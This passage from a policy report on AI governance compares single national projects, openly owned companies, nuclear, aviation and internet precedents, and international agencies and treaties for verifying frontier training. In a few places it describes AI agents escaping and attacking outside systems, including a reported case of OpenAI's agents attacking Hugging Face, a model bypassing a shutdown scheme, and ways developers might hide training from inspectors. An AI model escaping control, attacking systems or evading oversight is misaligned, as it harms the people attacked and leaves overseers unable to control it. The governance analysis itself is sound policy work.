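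These rules could slow the project a great deal. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that followed her rules strictly would probably have to pause. Unlike a company acting alone, it could pause without losing ground to a domestic rival. But its leaders would still be tempted to weaken the rules if China seemed close behind.

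Her design also bears on whether a single developer would still need centralised coordination. She has the board grant permission and the auditors do the checking, and keeps both separate from the people who build the models. A single project would still need oversight because it could make mistakes or hide them.

### Whether the checks could hold

The seven features deal mainly with accidents and misuse. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside her scope, though she says that an attempted coup inside the project might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Both responses depend on someone outside the plot still controlling the shutdown mechanism or the military.

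Her design would protect better against a rogue laboratory director than against a rogue president. One of her models for the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members the president appoints with the Senate's approval. No more than three can belong to the same party. These rules make it harder for a president to fill the board with loyalists, but they do not help if the president ignores the board's decisions and the project's staff obey him.

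Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had become hugely powerful, and has seen no plan that it considers nearly strong enough. Competition pushes companies to keep selling their best models, because a company that stops soon loses customers to a rival. A single project would be bound only by a rule, so somebody would have to notice if it stopped selling and force it to resume.

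At first, Congress could cut the project's money, courts could order it to stop, and researchers could resign. These checks would weaken as AI took over the researchers' work and the project began to earn its own income. Inspectors would also find it harder to understand what the project was doing. A check is more likely to last if it does not need the project's cooperation and outsiders can test it before the project becomes too powerful.

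Forethought suggests limiting the project to pretraining models and testing their safety, while several companies adapt the models and sell access to them. The companies would then have the expertise and the motive to complain if the project withheld its best work. But the project would still get the strongest models first, and could use them in secret.

Another option is to divide control of the data centres. Bostrom describes a system in which they keep running only while enough outside parties send digitally signed approval. He proposes it to protect foreign investors in an American company, but it could also restrain a national project. Suppose nine institutions, such as congressional committees, courts and allied governments, each held a key, and the data centres needed approval from six. Any four could then shut the project down by not sending approval. This would be harder to ignore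 than a written rule, but a president might pressure the key holders, and a model good at hacking might bypass the system. Four holders could also stop useful work for selfish reasons.

A second developer of similar strength may be a better check than either, because it would have its own experts, chips and models. But it would bring back some of the race that the merger was meant to end. No design for a single project yet clearly avoids this trade-off.

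### Openly owned companies

Bostrom's alternative, "open global investment", keeps the state separate from the developer. One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host government, presumably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them.

Shares could carry different voting rights. In Bostrom's example, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has ten and a Class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, while the others might go only to citizens of countries that accepted rules for responsible AI, or to founders. No country could own more than a set limit, perhaps 20%. Governments could make seizure harder by writing protections for investors into treaties, and companies could do so by spreading their data centres across several countries.

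He gives several reasons to prefer this to a national project. Property and company law are old and familiar, so they may survive a crisis better than a new institution would. Wealthy and influential people in many countries would own shares, which would give them a reason to defend the companies' independence. Rival governments could profit from American success, which might make them a little less eager to race or to sabotage it. The company and the government would also each hold real power, which he calls a kind of "dual veto".

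Bostrom also argues that his model would spread the benefits more widely. The Gini scale measures inequality from 0, where everyone has an equal share, to 1, where one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the Gini figure would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates a lower figure, 0.90 to 0.92, for worldwide stock ownership.

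This is a reasonable point about money, but a weaker one about control. In a company with 98 Class A shares, one Class B share and one Class C share, the owner of the Class C share could be entitled to 1% of the profits but have about 90% of the votes. Bostrom says votes should ideally be spread widely too, but founders might not agree to that. Within the US, a nationalised project would also share both profits and votes far more equally than the stock market does.

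Anthropic's listing in November 2026 moved the industry closer to Bostrom's model, but Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* warned that public shareholders would make any pause harder. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over about ten years and could not cancel about 80% of it, which gave it a strong reason to keep using the computers. Yet eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next training run. This is some evidence that a listed company can choose caution, though the delay was too short to test what shareholders would accept.

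The companies would need protection from more than seizure. A promise not to nationalise would not have stopped the Pentagon from cutting Anthropic out of defence work in their dispute. But protections could be too strong if they stopped a government from acting in an emergency. Bostrom would avoid this by letting the government block unsafe products and even halt the development of more advanced models.

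His model leaves open how many developers there should be. He allows for a version in which the government licenses one company and keeps others out of the market. That company would have no domestic rival to expose a secret loyalty, though its shareholders and the government might restrain each other. Having several companies would restore that protection but also bring back the race.

Bostrom also expects a fast-moving crisis to need more than ordinary regulation, because officials could not write new rules quickly enough. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, government representatives inside the company, or a board that continuously monitors the company's work. His model is an alternative to a state project, but it still relies on centralised oversight, and closer oversight will make it harder to keep the company and the government separate.

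## What nuclear energy, aviation and the internet show about central control

In 1946 five American consultants argued that no amount of oversight would make nuclear energy safe while nations or companies did the dangerous work themselves. They concluded that a single international body would have to own and run that work. Governments never created such a body, so the eighty years since are a partial test of the argument.

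### The case for international ownership

The consultants included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the atomic bomb, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. They advised a committee under Dean Acheson, the second most senior official in the State Department, and their work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, began by looking for an inspection system that could enforce a ban on atomic bombs. They concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not do it, for four reasons:

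1. Peaceful and military work are much the same for most of the way. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium for bombs, so if nations own reactors, a ban depends on their good faith.
2. Inspectors would have to follow every step from the mine to the weapon. One type of uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 of them, and they would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked.
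3. Talented people would not want a job that consisted of policing. An agency that did nothing else would fall behind the science, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle it had never heard of.
4. Nations that suspected one another of cheating would have a strong motive to cheat too.

Their solution relied on the physical fact that every route to a bomb began with uranium, because thorium, the only other candidate, cannot start a chain reaction without it. An Atomic Development Authority would therefore own the world's uranium and run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Nobody else could legally do any of this. A national uranium mine would itself be a violation and a "red light" to other countries, so inspectors who found one would not have to work out what the ore was for.

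Nations and companies would keep the safer activities, such as medical research and small reactors. They could also run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed would be very hard to turn into bombs. The consultants expected this to leave about half of all nuclear power open to competition. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that such denaturing is not technically possible. Without it, the Authority would have had to own or closely supervise much more of the industry.

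The argument is that two of the six functions are linked, because nobody can reliably check compliance unless a central body also does the dangerous development work. If that is true of AI, an international inspectorate would fail however well governments designed it.

### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch kept the Authority but added punishment for countries that broke the agreement. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded that no country be able to use its UN Security Council veto to escape that punishment. He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

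The order of the steps favoured the United States. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the plan would have begun with a survey of uranium, including Soviet resources, while the Americans kept their bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and would have to show both before America decided whether to go ahead with the plan. The plan also worried the Americans, because Acheson's committee estimated that merely explaining it to other countries could shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

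Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and only then consider how to enforce the ban, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. In November Stalin agreed to add permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposal, but within the Security Council system, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 31 December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

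A fairer plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials wanted atomic bombs to deter the larger Soviet army. Zaidi and Dafoe also describe a trade-off between openness and security, in which any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed so much that Stalin would have seen them as a threat.

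The failure therefore shows that rivals may refuse central ownership even when experts think it necessary, but it leaves open whether the Authority would have worked and whether the world could be safe without it.

### National ownership with international inspectors

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, followed by Britain, France and China by 1964. In 1957, governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. Its inspections, called safeguards, are meant to detect whether a country is diverting material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. The five countries that already had the bomb could keep it while they negotiated on disarmament, and all other members promised not to acquire one and to accept safeguards. Almost every country has signed, but Israel, India and Pakistan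 have not, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) notes.

This is close to the arrangement the consultants had called hopeless. Nations own the dangerous plants, and an agency with a few hundred inspectors for the whole world checks them. Even the checking is partly decentralised. Europe has its own nuclear inspectorate, Argentina and Brazil share one, and national intelligence services look for what inspectors miss.

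In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In January 2026 nine countries had them, with an estimated 12,187 warheads in total, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Several countries that could build a bomb, including Japan and Germany, have run nuclear plants under inspection for decades without building one.

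But some countries have broken the rules:

- Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme until the Gulf War of 1991, partly on a site that inspectors regularly visited. It used a method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War, and inspectors were not looking for it.
- North Korea's plutonium records did not match what inspectors found in 1992. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. SIPRI thinks it may now have about 60 warheads.
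- Libya bought enrichment equipment from a Pakistani smuggling network. It gave up its programme in 2003, after American and British intelligence had uncovered a shipment.

Iraq's deception fits the consultants' warning about factories that inspectors would not know how to look for. The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites and lets them take environmental samples, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

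Iran is the most serious current case. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the country had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That stockpile contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one weapon, so Iran had enough for about ten if it enriched the uranium further. Inspectors have had no access to the key sites since the bombing, and in November 2026 the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. The inspectors had measured the stockpile well while they had access, but they could not force Iran to let them back in.

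The wider system is also weakening. In February 2026, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired. In May, an NPT review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row, this time because of a deadlock over Iran, according to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026).

### Good design or good luck

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but several incidents have nearly led to a nuclear attack or an accidental explosion. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a Soviet naval officer, Vasili Arkhipov, reportedly refused to let his submarine fire a nuclear torpedo. In 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of five American missiles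 was false.

The absence of nuclear war since the Soviet test in 1949 is good evidence against a very high risk, such as 10% a year, but it cannot show whether the risk was acceptably low. If the risk was the same every year, the chance of getting through 77 years without a war was about 93% at an annual risk of 0.1%, and still 46% at 1%. Somebody who began by thinking these two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about a third.

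The consultants were too pessimistic about inspection. Japan and Germany have owned dangerous plants for decades without making bombs, though American protection gave them less reason to want any. The treaty exempted the great powers, so nobody has tested whether inspection could keep them disarmed, which was the consultants' main concern. The great powers had to rely on deterrence, the threat of retaliation, for their security.

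Whether the history refutes the 1946 argument therefore depends on the goal. International ownership was not necessary to keep the number of nuclear powers below ten or to avoid nuclear war for eighty years. It may have been necessary to prevent an arms race, which the consultants wanted to avoid but which happened anyway. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly on a dangerous technology. That seems right about what governments will accept, but partial enforcement may not be enough if one failure can be fatal.

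### Civil aviation

Between 1920 and 1945, people made a similar argument for putting aviation under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe consider these proposals the next best comparison after nuclear energy. An airliner could become a bomber, so supporters thought banning military aircraft would achieve little while nations kept their airlines. In 1932 France proposed international control of civil aviation and a bomber force for the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, but governments never agreed to it.

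Countries signed the Chicago Convention in 1944, which led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. ICAO sets standards for things like pilots' licences and air traffic control, while national authorities certify aircraft, license pilots and supervise airlines. A country that departs from a standard is supposed to notify ICAO. ICAO also audits countries' safety systems, but it cannot ground a plane.

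Other countries provide much of the pressure to comply. The European Union bans airlines it considers unsafe, and the United States stops airlines from opening new American routes if their home country's supervision falls short. An airline that wants to fly abroad therefore needs a competent regulator at home.

Having several regulators can also limit the damage when one makes a mistake. The US Federal Aviation Administration had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and many other countries did so before the United States. A single world regulator that had made the same mistake might have kept the model flying everywhere.

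Aviation is good evidence that shared standards do not need a central enforcer. But airlines and governments already have strong reasons to want safe flights, since crashes kill their own customers and citizens. Investigators can also learn from one crash before the next. ICAO also does not deal with the danger that led to the earlier proposals. People in the 1930s feared that bombers would destroy cities, as happened in the 1940s.

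### Internet names and addresses

The internet has no central owner, but one small part of it, the system of names, needs central coordination. When somebody types a web address, their computer looks up the name to find the right machine. If two organisations could each sell the same name to a different customer, a message to a bank might reach the bank when sent from one computer and a fraudster when sent from another.

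The internet's naming system is a hierarchy. The root, at the top, is a short list that tells computers where to look up endings such as .com or .fr. ICANN, a California nonprofit, coordinates the list, and did so under a contract with the US government until 2016. It also gives blocks of numerical addresses to five regional registries, which share them out. Twelve organisations run the servers that publish the root list, and they must all publish the same version.

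The internet needs a single record of who owns each name because people want short names they can remember, and two companies may want the same one. Uniqueness alone would not require a registry, since computers could pick very long random names and almost never choose the same one. Some newer systems record names on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no company is in charge, but everybody still has to use the same ledger.

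The internet does need some central control, but only for a narrow set of functions. As Cihon and colleagues point out, separate bodies deal with its technical standards, cybercrime, human rights and warfare, and the UN's Internet Governance Forum has no power even to settle common principles. ICANN has also resisted using its position for other purposes, refusing Ukraine's request in 2022 to withdraw Russia's top-level domains, such as .ru.

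| Function | Nuclear plan of 1946 | Nuclear energy today | Civil aviation | Internet names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | The Authority | Countries report to the IAEA | Countries report to ICAO and one another | Anyone can read the root list |
| Setting standards | The Authority | The IAEA and national regulators | ICAO | ICANN and open groups of engineers |
| Checking compliance | The Authority | Mainly the IAEA | National regulators, which ICAO audits | ICANN and the registries |
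| Granting permission | The Authority | National governments | National regulators | ICANN for new endings, registries for names under them |
| Controlling inputs | The Authority owns all uranium | Governments, through export controls | Mostly the market | ICANN and regional registries allocate addresses |
| Building the system | The Authority, for dangerous work | States and companies | Companies | Many separate networks |

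Frontier AI has no clear equivalent of the internet's root. Companies can train models without consulting a common list, and sharing a name does not make a model dangerous. A worldwide limit on compute would come closer, because it would require a total of every country's use. But each country could calculate that total itself if they all published figures that the others could verify.

### Six lessons from international institutions

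Cihon and colleagues looked at a wider range of institutions, mostly in trade and the environment, and drew six lessons. Two favour centralisation, two count against it, and two can do either.

1. **Political power.** A central body can influence even areas it does not govern. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade restrictions for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization (WTO). Without such a body, treaties can conflict. The agreement that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of chemicals called HFCs, which turned out to be a problem for the climate because they are potent greenhouse gases.
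2. **Efficiency and participation.** Hundreds of environmental agreements have their own meetings, staff and reports. Poorer countries and campaign groups struggle to take part in them all.
3. **Slowness and brittleness.** The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed to cut tariffs by 26% in eight months. A later round with 125 parties took 91 months to achieve a cut of 38%. A central body can also be easier to capture, because lobbyists have only one target.
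4. **Breadth against depth.** Strict rules put countries off joining. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval.
5. **Forum shopping.** With several bodies to choose from, countries pick the one that suits them. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over poorer countries' protests. But campaigners won a ban on landmines by leaving a forum that was making little progress.
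6. **Policy coordination.** A central body can keep policies consistent, but separate ones sometimes manage this themselves. Many separate trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, though it took decades.

These examples illustrate the lessons but do not show how often each one holds. The WTO also proved more fragile than its use as an example in the first lesson suggests. Its appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

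For frontier AI, the trade-off between breadth and depth may be mild at first. The United States and China have nearly all the leading developers, so a strict agreement between the two would cover most of the work. The agreement would become harder to maintain as costs fell and more countries had to join. Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central body could be worse than a fragmented system, because it might block better efforts. They do not think history shows which approach is better in general.

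### Where the comparisons with AI break down

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would need something inspectors can count, as they count uranium. Advanced chips are the best candidate, since few companies can make them. But chips have many more ordinary uses than uranium, and better software reduces the number needed for a given task. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of achieving a given AI test score has fallen 13-fold a year. If the uranium needed for a bomb had fallen at that rate, 25 kilograms would have become about 150 grams in two years, and inspectors would have had to search for much smaller amounts.

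The use of a facility is also harder to determine. Like the first enrichment plants, large data centres use so much power that they are hard to hide. But many operate legally, and nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. The consultants' "red light" worked only because the mere existence of a plant would have been illegal. A similar rule for AI would have to ban large data centres outside a central authority's control, or require equipment that shows what the chips are doing.

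Theft of model weights is harder to detect than theft of uranium. When somebody steals uranium, the amount left no longer matches the records. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place and can easily make more copies. Inspectors could therefore account for every chip in a country and still not know who had the model.

Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. Truman could offer to hand over American nuclear plants because his government owned them. A president would have to gain control of the AI companies before making a similar offer. Aviation is a better guide because it shows that private manufacturers can operate under strict public rules.

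The pace of change may matter more than any of this. The IAEA was founded 12 years after the first atomic bomb, and the NPT took effect 13 years after that. This delay was tolerable partly because bombs remained expensive and difficult to make. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, a treaty that takes even five years to negotiate could arrive too late.

Deterrence may not carry over to AI either. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, extra bombs add little to its security, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. An AI race might therefore have no natural stopping point. The danger of AI is also less obvious than the danger of nuclear weapons was after Hiroshima, which makes it harder to persuade governments to give anything up.

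In one respect, agreement on AI is easier than agreement on nuclear weapons was in 1946. The two superpowers then had incompatible economic systems and knew so little about each other that the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, surprised most American officials. Today's great powers know much more about one another, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the powers' interests conflict less directly.

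## International oversight without joint development

Governments can coordinate across borders while each keeps its own AI developers. The arrangements they have tried or proposed differ mainly in how much authority each state gives up.

| Arrangement | What a state gives up | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panels and dialogues | Almost nothing | The UN runs both |
| Incident channel | Some secrecy about accidents | The US and China have agreed to create one |
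| Mutual recognition of rules | Its own separate check on models that another state has approved | Some national institutes have agreed to test together |
| Inspecting agency | The privacy of its data centres | Proposed |
| Chip exports that depend on safety rules | The freedom to sell chips, or to buy them, as it likes | The US restricts exports, but not on this basis |
| Treaty limiting training | The freedom to build more capable models | Proposed |

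The European Union has more authority over AI than any worldwide body. Its 27 members have given the European Commission power to evaluate and restrict models, which shows that states can hand over real authority over AI. But they already shared a market and a court, and none of them is home to a leading frontier AI company.

### Sharing science, warnings and test results

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence but has no power over developers. In June 2026 it warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to the UN. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July, and the next will be in New York in May 2027. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the Dialogue's recurring themes, mostly access to AI, human rights and helping developing countries build their own capacity.

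An incident channel has the narrower purpose of letting one government tell another that an attack was an accident. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape and break into a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing might think Washington had ordered the attack, and a quick message could stop them from retaliating. But the sender has to know about the accident. OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face until afterwards, so the US government could not have warned anyone in time.

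Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to create a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China's State Council published almost the same wording, but used "AI" where the American text has Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House gave no start date for the channel and did not specify which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

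Even this was progress, because the US and Chinese governments had gone more than two years without official talks on AI (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations at their last meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, were mismatched because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

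Under mutual recognition, countries would accept the results of one another's tests, so a developer would not have to pass a slightly different test in each. But developers would take their models to the most lenient regulator. States would therefore need a minimum standard and some way to check that the others were applying it, which is the main argument for an inspection agency.

### An agency that decides who can buy chips

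Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, worked out such an agency in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The design has four steps:

1. Each country regulates its own developers. Anyone planning a training run above a threshold tells the government first and presents a safety case. The developer also protects the weights, reports how it uses its data centres and lets independent testers examine the model. In time, the regulator could refuse permission for the run or the release. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP, where a FLOP is one basic calculation.
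2. An International AI Agency turns these national practices into common standards and checks whether countries apply them. It begins with documents, moves on to remote monitoring of chips and eventually inspects data centres. It also helps more countries benefit from AI, which gives them a reason to join.
3. The countries that make advanced chips keep a register of who owns them. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the chip maker TSMC, would be enough to start one.
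4. Those countries stop selling large numbers of advanced chips to any state whose rules the agency has not certified. A state that later complies can buy again.

The last step gives the agency its influence. A state could stockpile chips, but they would soon be outdated. Many stages of chip production depend on one to three companies, whereas sensitive nuclear goods have six to 59 manufacturers each. The restrictions would affect few other buyers, because fewer than one chip in 400,000 is of the restricted kind.

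The agency would set standards and check compliance, the chip-making countries would control the main input, and national governments would still grant permission. The design therefore fits the weak form of the claim worldwide, but not the strong form. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive plan in which an international body would certify countries' regulators, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities, but would not inspect individual companies.

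Belfield expects the chip agreement to encourage smuggling, domestic chip production and methods that need less computing power. Countries that could not buy chips might also resent the division, as many resent the one between nuclear and non-nuclear states. He thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of mutual hostility and fears of Chinese espionage. But an agency without China would do little to slow the race between the two leading AI powers.

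China already cannot buy the best American chips, so a threat to withhold them would not persuade it to change its rules, but an offer to sell them again might. In November, Trump suggested that the US could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If he sells them without asking for anything on safety, the US will have given away part of what it could have traded for inspections.

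A more basic problem is that the United States might not qualify. It has the most influence over the supply of chips, but no federal law requires its developers to assess risks before training a frontier model or to have the model tested before release. Congress would probably have to complete the first step before the US government could credibly demand the fourth from other countries.

### A treaty that limits training

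Belfield's agency would let development continue under supervision. In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, proposed a treaty to stop development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require supervision for those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using today's models.

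The limit is very low. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the limit. To enforce the limit, governments would have to monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a chip announced in 2022. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit.

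Scher and colleagues would also ban research into more efficient training, because a limit on computing power alone would not stop progress. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a training run at the same limit would match one that needs 27 times as much computing power today. The coalition would have to keep lowering the limit or stop the research, and research is much harder to monitor than data centres.

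Governments would also want to know how the treaty might end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment. None of them defined the conditions under which it would have done its job and could lapse. Finke considers several possibilities for AI:

- A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers would spend the final months preparing to race. It creates the known last round that makes cooperation unravel in a repeated game.
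- A council of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough. Governments might weigh the risks differently from the council, and companies would try to meet its tests without solving the underlying problem.
- A treaty with no planned end could outlast the danger, and countries might refuse to join it.

Finke recommends keeping the limit in place for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it, and allowing a country to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about four months, so the other members would have time to respond. A country that prepared in secret before giving notice would gain a head start, but without a right to withdraw, it might cheat or never sign.

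The treaty would need to raise the limit for all members at the same time, because a country will not hold back for long while others go ahead. Finke's organisation could decide when, or the members could vote on it. Either way, no country could set its own limit, so this arrangement would be much more centralised than Belfield's.

### Counting chips, visiting data centres and checking workloads

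A treaty that sets a low limit on training compute is harder to verify than one that sets a high limit, because breaking it takes fewer chips. A secret training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 8,000 H100s for a year, while a run of 10^24 FLOP would need only about 80. Suppose a country has registered a million H100s and inspectors check whether a random sample of 400 are where they should be. If 8,000 are missing, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If 80 are missing, the chance is about 3%, and inspectors would have to check about 37,000 chips to raise it to 95%.

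Inspectors could check some chips' locations remotely by sending each chip a coded question and timing the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The check would fail if somebody extracted the chip's secret key and answered from another machine. A register also omits chips that smugglers moved before it existed and chips made in a secret factory.

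During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and other intelligence to check compliance with early arms agreements, without visiting each other's sites. Satellites could also help to locate large data centres, but would be much less useful for finding 80 chips in an ordinary building. Inspectors can learn more by visiting a site, but they may also see confidential information. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. To limit this problem, Belfield suggests that inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment.

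Inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing. In one proposed check, an inspector sends a calculation to a randomly chosen chip that is supposed to be idle. If the answer comes late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared run. In another, chips regularly record fingerprints of the weights they are training, and the developer later has to provide a training history that matches them. The inspector can repeat a small part of the training to check whether the history is genuine.

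These checks work best when training looks different from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the better ones, so much of the work resembles answering customers' questions. A developer might disguise such training as customer traffic, or split it between several sites. These checks also wouldn't detect that a researcher had discovered a more efficient way to train, so Scher and colleagues would rely on other sources, such as interviews and whistleblowers. Rendall and colleagues argue more broadly that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise.

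Verification between rivals is therefore most realistic for large training runs in large data centres. Verifying those runs would be enough to support an agreement on the pace of frontier AI development, provided that inspectors detected violations quickly, but not to enforce a nearly complete halt for decades.

### Diplomacy since September

About 20 countries and the European Commission called for an international response during the UN General Assembly in September. They wanted companies to submit to compulsory tests before release, and governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain thresholds (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

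The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down. Enikos.gr's *AI* reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, who helped to organise the statement, said he would prefer an agency like the IAEA. But neither the United States nor China signed, and Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026) notes that Britain, France and Italy did not sign either.

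In his speech to the General Assembly, Trump refused to accept any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The American government thus accepts the first two rows of the table but rejects a worldwide authority, which is listed further down.

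Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This promise is useful in a crisis but does not affect how either country develops frontier models. Three days before the meeting, the US had tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected.

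In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to help countries share AI's benefits and coordinate their rules. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. Chinese leadership could draw in countries that distrust the US. But if China and the US each led a separate body, neither body could reassure one country about the other's laboratories.

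Britain wants an agreement that includes both. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham hopes that the G20, a group of large economies, will sign a "Manchester Compact" at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four parts:

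- People must be able to notice problems in AI systems and intervene.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts must be able to assess how well companies manage the risks.
- AI must benefit the public, for example in science and medicine.

Burnham cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he also said the world could not wait a year to act. Independent assessment would go beyond dialogue if governments had to allow it. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes Trump as writing in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, so persuading him will be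 difficult.

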